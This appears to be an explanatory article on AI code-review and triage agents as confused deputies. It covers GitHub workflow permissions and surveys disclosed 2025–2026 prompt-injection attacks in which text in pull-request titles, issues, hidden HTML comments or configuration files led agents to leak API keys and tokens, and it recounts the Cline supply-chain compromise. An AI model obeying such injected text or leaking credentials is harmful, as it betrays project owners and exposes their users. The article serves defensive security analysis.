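# AI code reviewers as confused deputies: injected instructions, ambient authority and capability-based defenses

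## The confused deputy and the AI code reviewer

An AI code reviewer, or review agent, is a language model that uses tools to read proposed changes to a software project and comment on, approve or edit them. Anyone may propose a change to an open project, so an agent that holds the project's credentials routinely reads code and descriptions written by strangers. If a stranger's text steers the agent into using those credentials for the stranger, security researchers call the agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term dates from 1988, and the original case involved a compiler.

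### Pull requests, runners and tool calls

Most software projects use code hosts, websites that keep a project's files and their history in a repository. On GitHub, a widely used host, someone without write access to a repository can make a personal copy of it (a fork), change the copy and open a pull request. GitHub defines a pull request as a proposed change that a user submits and the repository's collaborators accept or reject. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, each one has a description, a comment thread, the results of automatic checks and a diff, which is a record of the lines added and removed. An outsider who opens a pull request writes its title, its description and every line that the diff adds.

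Opening a pull request can start automatic jobs, such as the project's tests. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub's own runners are new virtual machines, except for the smallest kind, and a job on one can copy the repository, install software and run commands. To act on the repository, the job needs a token, a secret string that lets its holder act on a repository or service. GitHub creates a token at the start of every job. It works only on the job's own repository and expires when the job ends, which on GitHub's machines is after six hours at most. Some review agents come with further permissions. According to *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the integration that runs Anthropic's Claude model inside such jobs relies on read and write access to the repository's files, issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests.

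A language model by itself only produces text. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a coding agent as a model, a set of tools and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the loop between them. The model reads everything gathered so far and outputs a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a request to read a particular file. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the text and returns it all to the model for the next step. GitHub's Copilot code review also works this way. It makes tool calls to gather context from the rest of the repository, beyond the diff (GitHub, *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*, 2026).

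Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the term to 2022. It gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In code review, the pull request takes the place of the CV. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on review agents in live jobs, accordingly classes the operator's prompts and the job's configuration as trusted, and the titles, descriptions, issue text and code under review as untrusted.

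In September 2026, a search by Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 job definitions on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. The search counted files that mention an agent, so it does not show how many projects let one run on an outsider's pull request without approval, which is the case the study tests. By default, Anthropic's integration does not run for users without write access, and GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that a fork's pull request triggers on a public repository. GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, is more open. According to GitHub's *Code review* documentation, it reviews every pull request in projects that have turned on automatic review, whether or not the pull request's author holds a Copilot license.

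Checking who started a run does not verify who wrote the text the agent reads. When a maintainer asks the agent to review a stranger's pull request, the maintainer passes the check, but the agent still reads the stranger's text.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output.

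Hardy's colleagues had made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. The compiler wrote these to a file in its own directory called STAT, a name the programmers had hard-coded. To let it write there, they gave it the operating system's "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its home directory. The same directory held BILL, the file with the billing information.

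A user learned the name BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open that file for writing. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm, and his analysis does not depend on it.

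Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to name those. It could refuse to write them in its own directory, but that directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might legitimately want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but the compiler would then need amending whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the license, and to notice the change they would have had to check every case in which the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile, the operating system's rules for opening files kept growing. New permissions opened holes in secure programs, and new restrictions broke working ones. The last time he wrote the rule down, it took fourteen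 "ands" and "ors".

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, writing that it "serves two masters". The customer lent it their own authority by running it, and the license gave it authority over the home directory. It needed the license to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. So the license, which the staff had granted for writing statistics, also covered the customer's unrelated request.

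The first fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or select one of its two authorities, before it opened a file. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, the system protected other things besides files, and the changes spread through the system. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it.

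### Ambient authority

Fifteen years later, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, distinguished two conditions that make such accidents likely. One is ambient authority, which they define as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone who has the right to enter. Unix file permissions work this way, since a program asks to open a file without choosing a credential to present. A program that cannot select the authority it is using cannot connect that authority with a purpose, so it cannot safely use the authority on behalf of another party.

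The other condition is that designation (naming a thing) is separate from authority (being allowed to use it). In Hardy's story, the customer supplied the name, but the permission came from the license. They were combined only at the operating system, which could not detect that they came from different people. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, gives Hardy's maxim as "don't separate designation from authority".

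The compiler's overly wide license was part of the problem, since the staff wanted it to write one file and gave it access to a whole directory. But the accident still happens in a simplified version by Miller and colleagues, where the compiler has access to BILL specifically to record billing. Hardy makes a similar point in an aside, noting that STAT needs protection too. If the license had covered only STAT, a customer could still have typed that name and ruined the statistics. Narrowing a permission reduces the damage a confused program can do, but the program can still be made to misuse the permission that remains. A review agent is therefore safer with a token that can only post comments than with one that can rewrite the repository, but a stranger may still be able to control what the comments contain.

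### From the compiler to the review agent

Most parts of the story have a counterpart on a code host.

| Tymshare | Code host |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The review agent: a model, and the harness that carries out its tool calls |
| The home files license | The job's token and any other credentials on the runner |
| STAT, the reason for the license | The review, the reason for the token |
| BILL, in the same directory | Whatever else the same credentials reach: other files, issues, secrets |
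| The customer who ran the compiler | The stranger who opened the pull request |
| The file name that the customer typed | The text of the title, description, comments and diff |
| The operating system, which checked the license but not the purpose | The code host, which checks the token but not the purpose |

Bouras and colleagues describe the same arrangement in coding agents generally, where the harness has the user's privileges and the model names the resources to act on. Inside the agent's working environment, naming a resource is often enough to act on it, which amounts to ambient authority. When a request reaches the code host, it carries a valid token but no record of whether it was prompted by the project's owner or by a comment in the stranger's diff.

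The analogy with Hardy's compiler is weakest at the file name. Hardy's customer could change only where the compiler wrote its usual debugging output. The stranger gives an AI reviewer prose, and the model chooses its next step based on all the text it is given. Such text can redirect a comment, but it can also change which tools the agent calls, in what order and for what purpose, so that the agent is no longer reviewing at all. In *Silent Egress*, a study of agents that fetch web pages, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) describe the difference in terms of what is ambiguous. In the traditional case it is unclear which principal, or party, the deputy serves, whereas with a language model it is unclear what the principal intended, because the model cannot reliably tell the user's request from instructions in the material it was asked to fetch.

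Switching between authorities is also harder for a model than it was for the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which authority they meant to use each time it wrote a file, and the new system call let them specify it in the code. A model has no such fixed points, because its decision to use a tool arises from the whole text at once. An outsider also has less authority to lend. A Tymshare customer could lend the compiler files and permissions, whereas an outsider on a public repository can do little more than read it, comment and propose changes. Even so, David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent could read a public pull request and comment on it, but it could not touch the project's secrets. Software outside the model would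 have to lower the privileges, because the outsider's text can influence the model.

Joining names to permissions would not fully solve the problem either. Hardy's customer named a file they had no right to use, and that error disappears if a name doesn't work without the right. But a stranger's text can still lead the agent to misuse something the owner deliberately gave it. Bouras and colleagues concede that this is possible with their own defense.

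### Competing definitions

Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from several sources, and a confused deputy as one manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. Much recent work on agents uses the term about as broadly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which analyzes systems of several cooperating agents, applies it to any agent with legitimate authority that an attacker redirects toward the attacker's own goal through injected content. By that definition, a review agent that leaks a token because it followed an instruction in a diff is clearly a confused deputy.

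*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where an authenticated user requests a resource without having permission for it and gets it because the agent has permission. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries and receives them from a personnel database that the employee is not allowed to open. Hardy's customer fits this definition well, but text in a stranger's pull request does not. It falls under what the paper calls indirect prompt injection, where the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the task that the authorized user set.

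The distinction matters in practice because the two cases call for different checks. If a project lets outsiders address its agent directly, and one of them asks for something that only maintainers may see, the agent only needs to act with the requester's permissions instead of its own. If the outsider puts the same request into a diff and a maintainer starts the review, that check lets the request through, because the requester is now the maintainer, who has every permission needed.

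The narrower scheme has trouble with the review's verdict. When text persuades an agent to approve a bad change, giving approvals may be exactly the agent's task, so it is not clear that the second condition for an injection holds. Siu and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a cooking assistant that chooses a payment method based on a recipe page. They count this as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, yet their formal condition for a secure action allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. The broad definition handles the false approval more easily because it depends only on whose authority the agent used and for whom.

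David C also uses the term broadly, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed. He says the same of SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token (here a fragment of text, not a credential) from all the text so far. He concludes that designers can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but should not expect to eliminate it, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

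That conclusion depends on treating the model as the deputy. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) places the deputy in the runtime, the software that receives the model's tool calls and executes them. He treats the model as an untrusted parser with no authority. The runtime becomes a confused deputy when it checks only that the requested tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, because the model then supplies both the action and the grounds for allowing it. On this view, the confusion can in principle be fixed, since a runtime is ordinary software, as Hardy's compiler was, and its designers can change what it checks. David C's practical advice is similar. He wants deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, whatever text has reached it.

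## What an AI reviewer reads and what it may do

The effect a stranger's text can have depends on what a review job gives the model to read and what it lets the model do. Both vary between products, and between projects that use the same product. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the manual for running its Codex agent in GitHub's automatic jobs, includes a sample review short enough to follow from start to finish.

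### One review from start to finish

The sample runs when someone opens a pull request, reopens it or adds commits to it, so the person who wrote the proposed change decides when the agent runs. GitHub sends the job a record of the event, which includes the pull request's title and description, and creates the job's token. The workflow file, where the project defines its automatic jobs, limits this token to reading the repository and writing to pull requests.

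The job then copies the code to the runner, a step known as the checkout. The sample checks out a trial merge, which is the project as it would look if the owners accepted the change. Every file that the outsider added or edited is now on the runner's disk among the owners' files. The token is usually there too, because GitHub's standard checkout step saves a copy on the runner unless the workflow turns this off, as Isbarov and colleagues point out. Later steps may be able to read it.

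Next the job starts the agent, which needs a prompt and a key to OpenAI's service. The project stores the key as a secret. In the sample, the prompt comes from a text file in the repository, but many jobs also paste the pull request's description into it. The security company Wiz reviewed several AI integrations for *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* and found that all put text from outsiders into their prompts.

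The model now reads the diff, opens other files and runs commands, and the harness adds each result to the text the model reads. The outsider wrote much of this too, and so has further chances to influence the model after the first prompt. The sample stops the agent from running commands as the machine's administrator, which OpenAI says protects secrets in memory. It also uses a sandbox, a restricted environment for programs, that lets the agent write only in its working directory.

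When the model finishes, ordinary code in a second job posts the model's last message as a comment on the pull request. The model therefore determines what the comment contains but not where it goes. This separation is incomplete because the first job's token can also write to pull requests. Anthropic's sample leaves more to the model because, according to Anthropic, its review job gives the model a tool that posts comments on individual lines of the diff.

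Some reviewers don't use the project's runner. Anthropic sells a hosted service, Code Review, that runs on Anthropic's machines, so it is kept away from secrets on the project's runners. It reviews a fork's pull request only when someone with write access asks, and Anthropic says its findings neither approve nor block the change.

### What an outsider can write

The title and description are the simplest channel, since the job receives them in the event record before it has copied any code. GitHub also allows up to 65,536 characters in a description, which Isbarov and colleagues put at about 22,100 tokens (fragments of text) for one of Anthropic's models.

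Outsiders can also write comments and issues, and in some projects a comment starts the agent. Anthropic's integration responds when someone with write access mentions it by name. The sample job for Cline, another coding agent, did not require write access when Isbarov and colleagues tested it, so anyone who could comment could start it.

A maintainer who reads these texts first may still miss part of them. GitHub descriptions and comments use Markdown, which allows HTML comments that a browser does not show, but the model receives the raw text with those comments included. Microsoft found instructions hidden this way in an issue on a public repository. Anthropic's integration removes HTML comments, invisible characters and several other kinds of hidden text before it builds the prompt. The model's input is then closer to what the maintainer sees, but an instruction can also be in plain view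 in a long description that nobody reads closely.

Filtering the code itself is harder. A diff can contain instructions in code comments, documentation or text that the program would display, and the agent has to read all of these to review the change. A misleading comment may be what a good reviewer should catch. Commit messages, the notes developers attach to each set of changes, can also carry instructions, and OpenAI advises projects to clean them before passing them to Codex.

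An agent may also read text that an outsider produced indirectly. One sample job reads the logs of failing tests in order to repair them, and a test's author can decide what the test prints when it fails. Isbarov and colleagues used this route to pass instructions to the agent from the repository owner's account. When they tried again from an outside fork, the job never started, because it checks for a detail that GitHub omits from a fork's event record. This blocked outsiders regardless of how the model would have responded to the text.

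### Configuration files

All of this text reaches the model as material to review, but a configuration file can reach it as instructions from the project's owners. Anthropic's agent looks for CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's for AGENTS.md and Google's for GEMINI.md. Owners use these files to describe their coding style and review criteria, and Anthropic's agent reads its file on every run. The hosted Code Review also accepts a file with instructions for reviews only, where owners can list folders or kinds of problem that the reviewer should not report. An attacker would want to give the same kind of instruction to keep a flaw from being reported.

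The harness finds a configuration file by its name and location, without checking who wrote it. If the job has checked out the trial merge and the pull request adds or changes such a file, the harness loads the outsider's version before the review begins, and the agent follows instructions the owners have not yet accepted. Anthropic's integration even instructed the model to "always read and follow" the file.

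According to Isbarov and colleagues, the model determines whether the agent obeys an instruction in a description, while the harness determines whether the agent receives a stranger's file as the owners' guidance. Once the file is loaded, the model cannot distinguish it from one the owners wrote. In their tests, instructions in configuration files often worked where the same instructions in a description failed. The harness in effect treats a file's name as proof that the owners approved its contents, which is reasonable only after a merge.

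Telling the model to distrust these files would defeat their purpose, because the agent has to learn the project's real conventions somehow. Isbarov and colleagues argue that guidance is of little use if the agent is free to disregard it. The number of such files is also growing. Google's agent loads custom commands from files in the repository, and Anthropic's integration supports custom tools written as code. The study did not test whether an outsider could use either feature.

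### What the agent can use

A workflow can narrow the permissions of the repository token. Anthropic's integration normally uses a GitHub app that several Anthropic products share. Owners who install it have to accept its full set of permissions, including some that the integration does not use. An organization that wants to grant less can create its own app with access only to files, issues and pull requests.

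The key to the model provider's service is on the runner because the agent needs it to work. Unlike the repository token, it usually remains valid after the job ends, and it isn't tied to one repository. Deleting the key from GitHub's settings does not cancel it, so the owners must also delete it in their Anthropic account. Some projects instead use a token from one developer's personal subscription. Anthropic also lets the job prove its identity with a credential from GitHub, so that no lasting key is stored.

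A runner can hold other secrets unrelated to reviewing. Microsoft lists cloud credentials, keys to outside services and tokens for publishing packages, which let their holder release new versions of the project's software. Owners may not realize the agent can reach these secrets. Wiz found that common steps for logging in to Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds leave credential files on the runner, where an agent that runs later in the same job may be able to read them. Hardy's compiler gained access to the billing file in much the same way.

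The agent's tools determine whether it can read those files, and each tool may have different limits. In April 2026, Microsoft found that Anthropic's integration ran commands in a sandbox that removed secrets from their environment, but the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could access the provider's key. Anthropic blocked that access in May.

Shell access, the ability to run commands on the machine, varies even more. In the sample jobs that Isbarov and colleagues tested, Anthropic's reviewer could only view pull requests and comment on them. Google's could run five commands that print or search text, and Cline's could run commands without restriction. Wiz compared the default tools of four integrations. Google's could write files, push changes to a repository and open pull requests. GitHub's general-purpose integration for calling a model could not write files, run commands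 or push changes.

Restricting the agent's network access does not stop it from sending data out. In some of the jobs that Isbarov and colleagues ran, the sandbox blocked connections to outside addresses, but a reviewer still has to publish its review. On a public project, the stranger can read the review comments, which could contain secrets, and may also be able to read the job's log.

The reviewer's verdict can also affect whether a change is merged. OpenAI suggests using Codex to "gate changes", so that a pull request must pass the agent's check before it can go ahead. Anthropic's hosted reviewer always returns a neutral result, but a project can write its own job that reads the number of serious findings and blocks the merge if there are any. In such a project, a stranger who persuades the agent to report nothing removes an obstacle to the merge, even if the agent's token cannot approve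 anything.

### GitHub's two pull request triggers

Whether an outsider's pull request reaches a job that holds these credentials depends largely on which event starts the job. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares the platform's two events for pull requests.

| When a pull request comes from a fork | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that GitHub runs | The version in the trial merge | The version on the project's default branch |
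| Code that the job checks out by default | The trial merge | The project's default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can have write access |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

Projects use `pull_request` mainly to test proposed code. Because the workflow file comes from the trial merge, a stranger can change the job, and the changed job could print any secret it received. GitHub therefore withholds secrets from forks and makes the token read-only. GitHub (2021) says it added `pull_request_target` because these limits made it hard for jobs to label or comment on outside pull requests. The newer event runs the owners' version of the workflow, so GitHub considers it safe to supply secrets as long as the job does not execute the fork's code.

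Under `pull_request`, an AI reviewer cannot call the model because it lacks the provider's key, and it cannot post a comment because its token is read-only. Owners who want automatic reviews of strangers' code therefore have a reason to choose `pull_request_target`. Isbarov and colleagues switched Google's sample job to `pull_request_target` for this reason. Google documents this option with a security warning.

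GitHub advises that a `pull_request_target` job may inspect a fork's code as data but must never execute it. This rule works for ordinary programs because a malicious build script does nothing until something runs it. The rule is much weaker for a language model, because a diff can steer an agent that only reads it, as the rule allows.

The choice of event also affects whose configuration file the agent loads. Under `pull_request`, the file may be the stranger's, but a fork's job has little authority to misuse. Under `pull_request_target`, the job has the secrets, but by default it checks out the owners' branch, so the agent loads the owners' file. The danger arises when a job uses `pull_request_target` and then fetches the fork's code, because this puts the stranger's file and the owners' secrets on the same machine.

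In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed its standard checkout step to refuse a fork's code in such jobs unless the owners explicitly allow it. The change does not cover jobs that fetch the code another way, or jobs that a comment starts. It also cannot affect the title and description, which arrive without a checkout. GitHub then introduced a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` in all public repositories unless the owners' own policy allows it. The default policy does not affect private repositories. GitHub postponed enforcement by a month, to December 2 (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

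Other events can also trigger workflows that process an outsider's text and have access to secrets. Wiz lists new issues, comments on issues and posts in a project's discussion forum. It also lists comments on lines of a diff, although according to GitHub's documentation, these are restricted in the same way as `pull_request`. Administrators of private repositories can also choose to send secrets and tokens with write access to jobs from forks, according to RunsOn, a company that provides runners.

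GitHub can also hold an outside contributor's job until a maintainer approves it. The agent doesn't run without approval, but after approval it gets the same text from the contributor and the same authority as it would have without the check.

### How many projects are exposed

Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 workflow files for Anthropic's integration in September 2026, whereas Wiz had earlier counted more than 12,000. For Google's integration, Isbarov and colleagues found 1,600 and Wiz more than 1,000. Use has probably grown quickly, though the two teams may have counted differently.

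Neither count measures exposure, because a workflow file may define a job that runs on a schedule or that only project members can start. Anthropic notes that on a public repository, its sample workflow for automatic reviews works only for pull requests from that repository's branches, because forks get no secrets. By default, the OpenAI and Anthropic integrations reject users without write access. Wiz found no such check in five others, including Google's and a separate security reviewer from Anthropic, so a project's exposure depends partly on which integration it uses. The counts also miss some projects, because a hosted reviewer needs no workflow file.

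Isbarov and colleagues left the Claude and Codex review jobs on `pull_request`. Under GitHub's rules, a job from a fork of a public repository would then have neither the provider's key nor a token with write access. Their attack results for those two agents therefore apply most directly to projects whose settings supply the key, such as a private repository that sends secrets to jobs from forks.

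Counting the exposed projects would require checking each workflow's trigger, checkout, permissions and tools, and settings outside the workflow file, such as the rules for approving outside contributors. Wiz found vulnerable configurations in projects with a combined total of more than 200,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks), so some well-known projects were exposed. This finding doesn't show how common the problem is.

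## Attacks on review agents disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Security researchers have taken over agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub using text that any outsider can post. Most of the published cases involve agents that write code or triage issues (sort and answer new bug reports), and fewer involve agents that review changes. One likely reason is that GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by a fork's pull request, but not from jobs started by a new issue. The cases are still relevant to reviewers, because the same products often do all three tasks with the same credentials. Nearly all were demonstrations on test repositories, but in the case of Cline, a coding agent, an intruder put unauthorized software on users' machines.

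### Agents that review code

Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic integration that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes how the security researcher Aonan Guan took it over using only a pull request's title. Anyone who could open a pull request could write the title, and the integration pasted it into the prompt without filtering it. The integration set no limits on the agent's tools, and the commands the agent ran inherited every secret in the job's environment. Guan's title led the agent to collect the Anthropic key and the repository token and report them as a security finding. The job posted that finding as a comment on the pull request, and the key and token also appeared in the job's log.

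Guan reported the problem in October 2025. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that he had at first shown only that the agent would run a harmless command, and that Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal credentials. He showed that it could. In November, Anthropic paid him a $100 bounty and raised the problem's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It blocked the command he had used and added a warning to its documentation. An update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the method still works in principle, because the agent keeps tools a reviewer does not need. However, Guan had not tried to get past the fix.

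Anthropic warns users of *claude-code-security-review* that the integration "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. It recommends that a maintainer approve every outside contributor's job before it runs. A maintainer might well notice a strange pull request title, but to catch an instruction in the diff, they would have to read the whole diff first, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

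Guan ran his test in his own repository. On a public repository with GitHub's default settings, a job from a fork would have had no key to steal. Guan acknowledges this, but adds that some repositories give secrets to such jobs. His attack threatened those repositories, and he does not estimate how many there are.

The file-reading tool that Microsoft found outside the sandbox belongs to Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose integration that projects use to review pull requests and answer issues. An outsider could write text in an issue, a pull request description or a comment, and in Microsoft's test such text led the agent to obtain the provider's key with this tool. The key could then appear in a comment or the log, or be sent to an outside web address, depending on how the project had set up the job.

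Two other safeguards failed in the same test. The model did not refuse to reveal a credential, and GitHub's secret scanner, which redacts credentials it recognizes, did not recognize this one. Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the running system for an hour, but it found nothing. They found the gap only after giving that model the integration's source code and directing its search themselves.

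Microsoft reported the problem on April 29, 2026, Anthropic fixed it on May 5, and Microsoft published its account in June. The test used a laboratory workflow that let users without write access start the agent. Anthropic turns the sandbox on automatically for such workflows, so the test covered the configuration meant to handle text from strangers safely.

Anthropic's fix stopped the file-reading tool from opening a set of sensitive system files. Like the blocked command in the security reviewer, this closes only the known route of attack. Hardy rejected a similar repair for his compiler for the same reason.

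In both of these cases, the outsider's text accompanied the code. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that spread the text through the code itself. The institute, a policy research group, tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as command-line programs that a developer asks to check the security of an outside library. Anyone who could write the library's source code could make the agent run code of their choice with the authority of the developer who started the check. The attack worked with the standard setup in each product's automatic mode and needed no configuration file. It is a proof of concept, but inspecting code that nobody trusts yet is a common reason for using such an agent. GitHub's rule about withholding secrets from forks would not have helped, because the agent ran outside GitHub's jobs.

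An attacker may not need injected instructions. In October 2026, Jingzhi Gong, Jie Zhang, Gunel Jahangirova and Meng Wang published a study in which the attacker submits a flawed change, edits it in response to the reviewer's comments and resubmits it until the reviewer approves it with the flaw still there. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Code Reviewers Can Coach Attackers to Approval* (2026), an AI-generated article, this succeeded 20.8% of the time when the reviewer explained its objections and 11.9% when it gave only a verdict. At least one of the defenses tested caught each successful attack, but those defenses cost several times as much as an ordinary review. The study did not include GitHub's Copilot, but GitHub has begun to let Copilot's approval count toward a merge, so an outsider could try the same attack on a project that relies on that approval.

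### Agents that triage issues

In December 2025, the security scanner company Aikido published Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, which describes an attack on the triage agent that sorted issues for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Anyone could open an issue, and the workflow put the issue's title and text into the prompt. The agent had Google's model key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could edit issues and pull requests.

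Google had limited the agent to four commands, which printed text or viewed, edited and commented on issues. The injected text led the agent to use the edit command to write the model key and the repository token into the issue, where any visitor could have read them. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido calls its finding the first confirmed real-world demonstration of such an attack, but its researchers worked on a private copy of the repository with test credentials and obtained no valid Google tokens.

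Aikido also found risky workflows with the same pattern at five or more Fortune 500 companies, though Daelman notes that only some of the workflows had a confirmed attack route. Aikido found that turning off the write-access check in Anthropic's integration almost always made it possible to steal a powerful repository token. OpenAI's integration became vulnerable only when a project had loosened two separate settings.

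Guan later attacked Google's integration with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They put instructions in an issue's title and comments, and the agent posted its own Gemini key as a public comment. Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix was to add more warnings to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The agent kept the same tools, so the protection depends on the model following those warnings rather than the injected instructions.

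These were all researchers' tests, but Microsoft has also seen other people try injections in public repositories that use agents from several vendors. One issue looked like an ordinary feature request. The agent that handled it could search the repository, read files and open pull requests, with no human check between those steps. It proposed a change to a documentation page that would have sent visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in, to the attacker. The attacker had no write access and relied on the agent's ability to open a pull request. The change would have harmed visitors only if somebody had merged it. Microsoft believes the attacker was using this repository, a copy of a well-known documentation project, to test the text before using it elsewhere.

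A triage agent can also leak private data. In July 2026, Noma Security described an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in GitHub's automatic jobs. Levi's *GitLost* reports that an outsider could post an issue in an organization's public repository and obtain data from its private repositories. The attack used the agent's authority to read both. Noma's researchers carried out the attack themselves, and The Stack's *How one word allowed a security researcher to steal private data* reports that it defeated the agent's guardrails.

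A month earlier, Microsoft had recommended the design of Agentic Workflows as protection against the theft of secrets. Both findings can be right, because a design can keep tokens away from the model and still let it read more than the outsider is allowed to see.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single issue from an untrusted user could compromise a project's automatic jobs. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Meged had stolen secrets from the vendors' own repositories with the agents in their default configurations. This makes it harder to blame careless users.

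Some of the flaws Meged found did not depend on a model following injected instructions. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* describes a flaw in Google's agent that let a file in the repository run commands on the runner before the sandbox started. Google could fix this like any other software bug, and later versions do not have it. In OpenAI's agent, an attacker's instructions persisted from one pass of a job to the next. Nobody had confirmed widespread use of these attacks when Meged disclosed them.

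### The Cline compromise

Developers use Cline in their code editors or from the command line. On December 21, 2025, the company behind it added a triage agent to its repository, using Anthropic's integration. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026).

The triage job's repository token could only read the code and write to issues, but the job could also write to a cache, a store of files that a repository's jobs share to save time. Cline's nightly release job took files from the same cache and held the tokens for publishing new versions of the software. An outsider who controlled the triage agent could therefore reach the release job through the cache. Cline had limited the token but not the job's access to the cache, which is an example of ambient authority because GitHub gives jobs that access whether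 or not they use it.

The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that the nightly tokens were so valuable because they could also be used to publish the version of Cline that most people use. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher rather than for each extension. On npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, Cline published its test and regular versions under one package name.

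Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, and got no substantive answer despite several more attempts, including a message to Cline's chief executive. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong npm token. They checked npm's page for the organization, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked.

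The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold valid Cline credentials, and Khan passed the message on. Cline answered on February 11 that it had revoked every publishing token. It had also compared its past releases with the source code and found no unauthorized ones.

On February 17, somebody used the remaining npm token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an instruction that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is not malicious, though users had not agreed to install it. The editor extensions were unaffected. The command-line program had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report reproduced in AI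 Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The intruder could have used the same token to deliver malware.

Prompt injection probably led to the harm, but the link is unconfirmed. Khan tested the injection only on his own copy of Cline's repository. He found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's own cache between January 31 and February 3. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, but he could not establish that the intruder had used it. Cline has since changed its npm release job to prove its identity to the registry each time it publishes, so there is no lasting token to steal or forget.

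Outsiders have also attacked jobs that contain no AI. On September 1, 2026, somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden commands to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, explains that the commands could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into a script. The security company Radware found evidence that this had happened in two cases, but could not tell whether any code had changed. Triage agents receive text through the same channel, but the remedy for a script is more certain. A programmer can rewrite the script to treat the text purely as data, which David C argues a language model cannot do.

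### Agents that write code

GitHub's Copilot coding agent writes code for issues that a maintainer assigns to it and opens a pull request. GitHub released a preview on May 19, 2025, and Khan reported an attack on it two days later. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* explains that anyone could open an issue on a public repository and edit it just after a maintainer had assigned it, so the agent read text that the maintainer had never seen. The agent had permission to add code to the project's own repository, including definitions of automatic jobs, and in the attack it added a new job on a branch. The outsider could then start that job and use it to collect the project's secrets.

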